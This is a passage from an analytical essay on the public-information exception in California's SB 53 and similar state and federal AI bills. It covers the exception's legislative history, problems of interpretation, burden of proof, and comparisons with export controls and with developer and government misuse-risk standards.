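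If the exception applies, the developer doesn't have to include the risk in its published assessments. Any resulting harm also doesn't count as harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one of the kinds of incident that developers must report to the state. But SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so the exception would not protect a developer from an ordinary lawsuit over the same harm.

### From difficulty to availability

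The exception goes back to SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill's March 2024 version, under which a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause mass casualties or similar harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. This was close to a test of uplift. Finding the same information on a public page would not have been enough to pass the test, because the harm might still have been much harder to cause with only that page.

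In June 2024, amendments replaced the bill's test of difficulty with a test of public availability. The marked-up bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) deletes the older test and excludes harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible". Read literally, the exclusion might have covered information found only in a single copy of a thesis in a public library.

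The version that passed in August was narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the information had to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a model the bill covered. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill therefore covered only marginal risks, not material that is "easily googleable". A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objected to the claim that the bill excused all public information, pointing out that a developer could still be liable for harm from information an ordinary person could not reasonably get.

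SB 1047 separately excluded harms that the developer's actions had not caused or materially enabled. According to the summary, judges would often have considered whether the attacker could have done the same harm anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk and to compare models with older technology such as search engines. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead authors, also co-wrote the 2024 law review article and the position paper that helped spread the availability claim.

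SB 53 was meant to put the group's advice into practice, but at first it had no exception for public information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the July version's definitions, which cover "expert-level assistance" with weapons and do not mention availability. The last round of amendments added the exception, and the committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee does not name the opponents who wanted the exception. The three business groups whose letter it reprints complain about other things, such as trade secrets and fines.

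| Version | How it treats public information |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | No exception, but the harm must be much harder to cause without the model |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Exception if the information is publicly accessible |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Exception if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from a source other than a covered model |
| SB 53, July 2025 | No exception |
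| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Exception if the public can get it in a substantially similar form without using any foundation model |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's final definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exception. The act is an amendment that replaces the text of a 2025 law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

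### One sentence or the whole answer

The exception covers "information" but does not specify how much of it to compare at once. When the chatbot combined six forum posts into instructions for repairing a mantel clock, every step was already publicly accessible, so the exception covers them all if each step is compared separately. But no public source contained anything like the whole answer, which matters if the answer is compared as a single piece of information.

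The wording slightly favours judging the answer as a whole, because the information must be accessible in a similar "form" from "a source". Six posts by different people who don't mention each other are not obviously "a source" for one repair guide. The committee's September paraphrase also uses the singular, "a publicly available source". But California's codes have a general rule that singular words include the plural, so a developer could argue that "a source" includes all six posts.

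A developer could also split a long answer into sentences and find a public page for each. If that were enough, the exception would cover almost anything a model assembled from public facts, even if combining them took a lot of work. American courts and agencies have sometimes treated a compilation as more revealing than its parts, but SB 53 doesn't mention compilations.

### Accessible to whom, and when

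SB 1047 would have judged accessibility by what an ordinary person could reasonably do, but SB 53 has no such standard. A developer could argue that lawmakers knew the earlier wording and chose not to use it, so a page counts as accessible if anyone is allowed to read it. The council minutes that give the Alder Bridge's opening date would then count, even though only a bridge historian would think to look there.

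The opposite argument is that "publicly accessible" already means accessible to the public in practice. A vetoed bill is also weak evidence of what lawmakers meant by a different bill a year later, particularly since they changed several other parts of the exception at the same time. Under either reading, it is unclear whether a paywalled paper counts.

The exception is written in the present tense, which suggests that the information must be accessible when someone assesses the risk. A page that was online during training but has since disappeared would then not count. The exception is harder to apply when information becomes public only after a model provides it. If a model gives a new answer in March and an independent researcher publishes the same thing in June, the information becomes publicly accessible, but the model was the only source for three months. The law requires developers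 to assess the risk before release, so they can't rely on information published later.

### How similar, and to what

Courts use the phrase "substantially similar" in copyright cases to help decide whether someone copied another person's creative expression. That test is an awkward guide here because copyright does not protect facts. Two recipes can give the same oven temperature and proving time in different words, and a baker would learn the same information from either.

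The word "form" must add something, or lawmakers could have left it out. It might mean only that the source has to give the information in usable detail. A page saying "bake until done" would then not be similar to a recipe with times and temperatures. "Form" might also cover presentation. A chatbot can turn a 300-page clock manual in German into ten English steps for one particular clock. The manual contains the same facts, but few people would call its form similar. If presentation counts, the exception accounts for some of the difference in effort that the availability claim's third premise is about.

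The exception is clearer about other AI models. SB 1047 ruled out only models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost as public sources, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer. SB 53 rules out every foundation model, so showing that Beam adds little beyond Kimi K3 would not qualify an answer for the exception.

People post chatbot answers on websites, and such a page might count as a public source because a website is not a foundation model. If it did, anyone could make an answer count as publicly accessible by copying it into a forum. A court would probably want to avoid that result, but someone would first have to show that a model had written the page.

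### Information and assistance

The definition covers "expert-level assistance", while the exception covers only "information". If the two words mean different things, a developer could show that every fact in a conversation was public and still have to address the risk from the model's help. Suppose the clock's owner sends a chatbot a photograph, and the chatbot notices a bent tooth, suggests a test, and changes its diagnosis when the owner reports the result. Every fact it used might be in a manual, but the diagnosis of that clock and the exchange that led to it were not.

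Three things favour this narrow reading of the exception. Lawmakers used different words in neighbouring paragraphs of the same definition. The law requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, and a broad exception would work against those purposes. Finally, the committee's September analysis contrasts a search engine, which can point someone to information, with a frontier model, which can "synthesize that information and guide a user". The committee wrote that analysis after the exception was in the bill.

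A developer would argue for the broad reading on the grounds that a chatbot outputs only text, and all text is information. If advice never counted as information, the exception would apply only to models that recite facts, which were not lawmakers' main concern. The committee also lists the exception among concessions to the bill's opponents, which suggests that lawmakers wanted it to have some effect.

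The narrow reading seems better to me as a matter of language, but "seems" is about as far as the text goes.

It gives each word a distinct meaning, so a developer is not responsible for facts that anyone can look up but is still responsible for a model that teaches, troubleshoots and plans.

### Who decides

Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgement. Each large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets its own thresholds, assesses its own models and publishes a summary of the results. It must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement.

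Only California's Attorney General can sue for breaches of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly declared an answer public after a careful search would probably avoid a penalty for the false statement, but one that never searched would find it harder to defend its statement as reasonable.

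SB 53 sets no burden of proof for the exception, although it does for some other disputes. If a whistleblower shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. For the exception, a court would have to apply California's general rule that each side proves the facts essential to its own claim or defence. The Attorney General would argue that the exception is a defence, which the developer must prove. The developer would argue that it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the state must prove that the information was not public. Who bears the burden could decide a case, because it is very hard to prove that no similar source exists anywhere.

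SB 53 also doesn't give any agency the job of explaining the exception. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but catastrophic risk is not one of them. New York's law, by contrast, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law, and it could use this power to define "substantially similar". New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

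Outsiders will find it hard to check a developer's judgement because both laws let developers redact parts of what they publish to protect public safety, among other reasons. A side-by-side comparison of a hazardous answer and its source is an obvious candidate for redaction. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### What a trace would prove

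A trace to one public document that closely matches the whole answer would be good evidence for the exception. Verbatim overlap is usually less informative than support, but it would be more useful than normal here, because a public page that gives the clock repair in nearly the same words and order as the chatbot is clearly similar in form.

The developer would not need a trace to prove this, because the exception doesn't mention training data. A library book that the model never learned from would serve equally well. Neither a trace to private text nor a high influence score would be enough by itself.

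A trace that found only partial sources might even hurt the developer's case. It would show that the facts were public, but also that the model had to assemble them, which is evidence that the answer was not available in a similar form elsewhere.

Because the exception compares documents, and uplift studies compare people, the two can give opposite results. The clock repair shows how.

| What the evidence shows | SB 53's exception | An uplift study |
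|---|---|---|
| One clear public page gives the whole repair, and beginners find it easily | Applies | Little or no gain from the model |
| One obscure public page gives the whole repair, and beginners almost never find it | May well apply | Large gain |
| Six public posts give one step each | Unclear | Depends on how well people combine them alone |
| No public source gives the repair, but people do no better with the model | Does not apply | No gain |

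The second case is the most worrying, because a developer could lawfully leave out a risk that a trial had shown to be real. In the last case, the developer has another ground for leaving out the risk, because a catastrophic risk exists only if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, and a model that gives people no measurable help may not. SB 53 therefore contains a test of effect as well as a test of availability, but a developer that satisfies the availability test never has to apply the effect test.

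### The federal proposals

The same exception appears in a bill before Congress. Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats SB 53's wording on public information almost exactly. In the part of the definition about weapons, it uses "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of California's "expert-level assistance" and adds cyber weapons to the list.

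This change would largely settle the argument about information and assistance in the developers' favour. A developer could concede that its model tutors people and still argue that the tutoring is publicly available. It is less clear what would count as publicly available tutoring. A human expert who answers questions on a forum might. So might a rival's free chatbot, because this part of the definition, unlike the exception, doesn't rule out foundation models as a source. If chatbots do count, each developer could cite its rivals' chatbots as the public source, which California's wording prevents.

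The bill states a burden of proof in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An imminent catastrophic risk is a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so the Secretary would presumably have to show that the model's assistance was not publicly available. To show this, the government would need its own search of public sources, its own trial with people, or both.

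The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The organisation would have access to unredacted records, so it could compare hazardous answers with their supposed sources without publishing either.

In its July form, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties of this kind, and its sponsors' summary names the California and New York laws as targets. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December 2026 that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. It also described two other proposals that would give government officials a larger role in judging models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.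 None of the three proposals has become law.

### Export controls

A much older American rule depends only on whether information is available. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, including technical information, but they mostly don't apply to information that is already "published". Information counts as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on, for example from an open library, a public website, or a journal that anyone may subscribe to.

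A document can count as published even if a reader could not find or understand it. The only thesis on the Alder Bridge would count if the university library that holds it is open to the public. This makes the rule predictable, so a scientist can tell before a conference whether a talk is legal. The rule suits the scientist, who is passing on something that others could already pass on. It suits a chatbot less well, because the chatbot may also find the thesis, translate it and apply it to the user's problem.

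This rule has exceptions. Since 2020, computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver have stayed under legal control even after someone posts them online. Making the part from such a file takes far less skill than making it from a drawing. For guns, then, the government decided that putting information into a new form could matter even when the information was already public.

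### Standards that compare people

Most official guidance on AI misuse is about what a model enables people to do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It describes the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the harm they could do. The Code has no exception like California's. A public document would be relevant only to the extent that it showed the barrier was already low.

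The Code also lists kinds of evidence. Model tests include question sets, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour, and human uplift studies. Background evidence includes web searches, literature reviews and analyses of what other models on the market can do. A developer could use web searches and literature reviews to find out what was already public. The list doesn't include tracing answers to their sources. It does include reviews of training data, but the example given is looking for signs of tampering.

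The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. The revised draft puts more weight on marginal risk, so a developer should compare its model with what people could already do using other tools. Finding the same information online would be the first step in an assessment, because the developer would still have to consider how much easier the model made the task.

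The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on models with downloadable weights. It assessed how much risk these models added beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended the government keep collecting evidence. The report dates from the time of the first small uplift trials, so it is now useful mainly as history.

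Developers also define their own thresholds by a model's effects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" level for biology and chemistry at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, that would enable someone with basic technical training to create a known threat. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from rising with every release, but it also makes the comparison harder to test as time passes, since nobody can now recruit people who have only the web of 2021.

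Meta's framework of February 2025 was more favourable to developers. Its most serious level applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model could fall below that level if there was another way to achieve the same result. A lower level covered models that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario. Amazon's criteria are stricter about evidence, requiring a material gain in two separate comparisons, but they also measure what people achieve. A developer could apply any of these thresholds without knowing which documents its model had learned from.

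These policies also handle doubt differently from California's exception. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its "High" level safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. SB 53 has no rule for cases where a developer can't tell whether an answer is publicly accessible in a similar form, so the developer may decide for itself.
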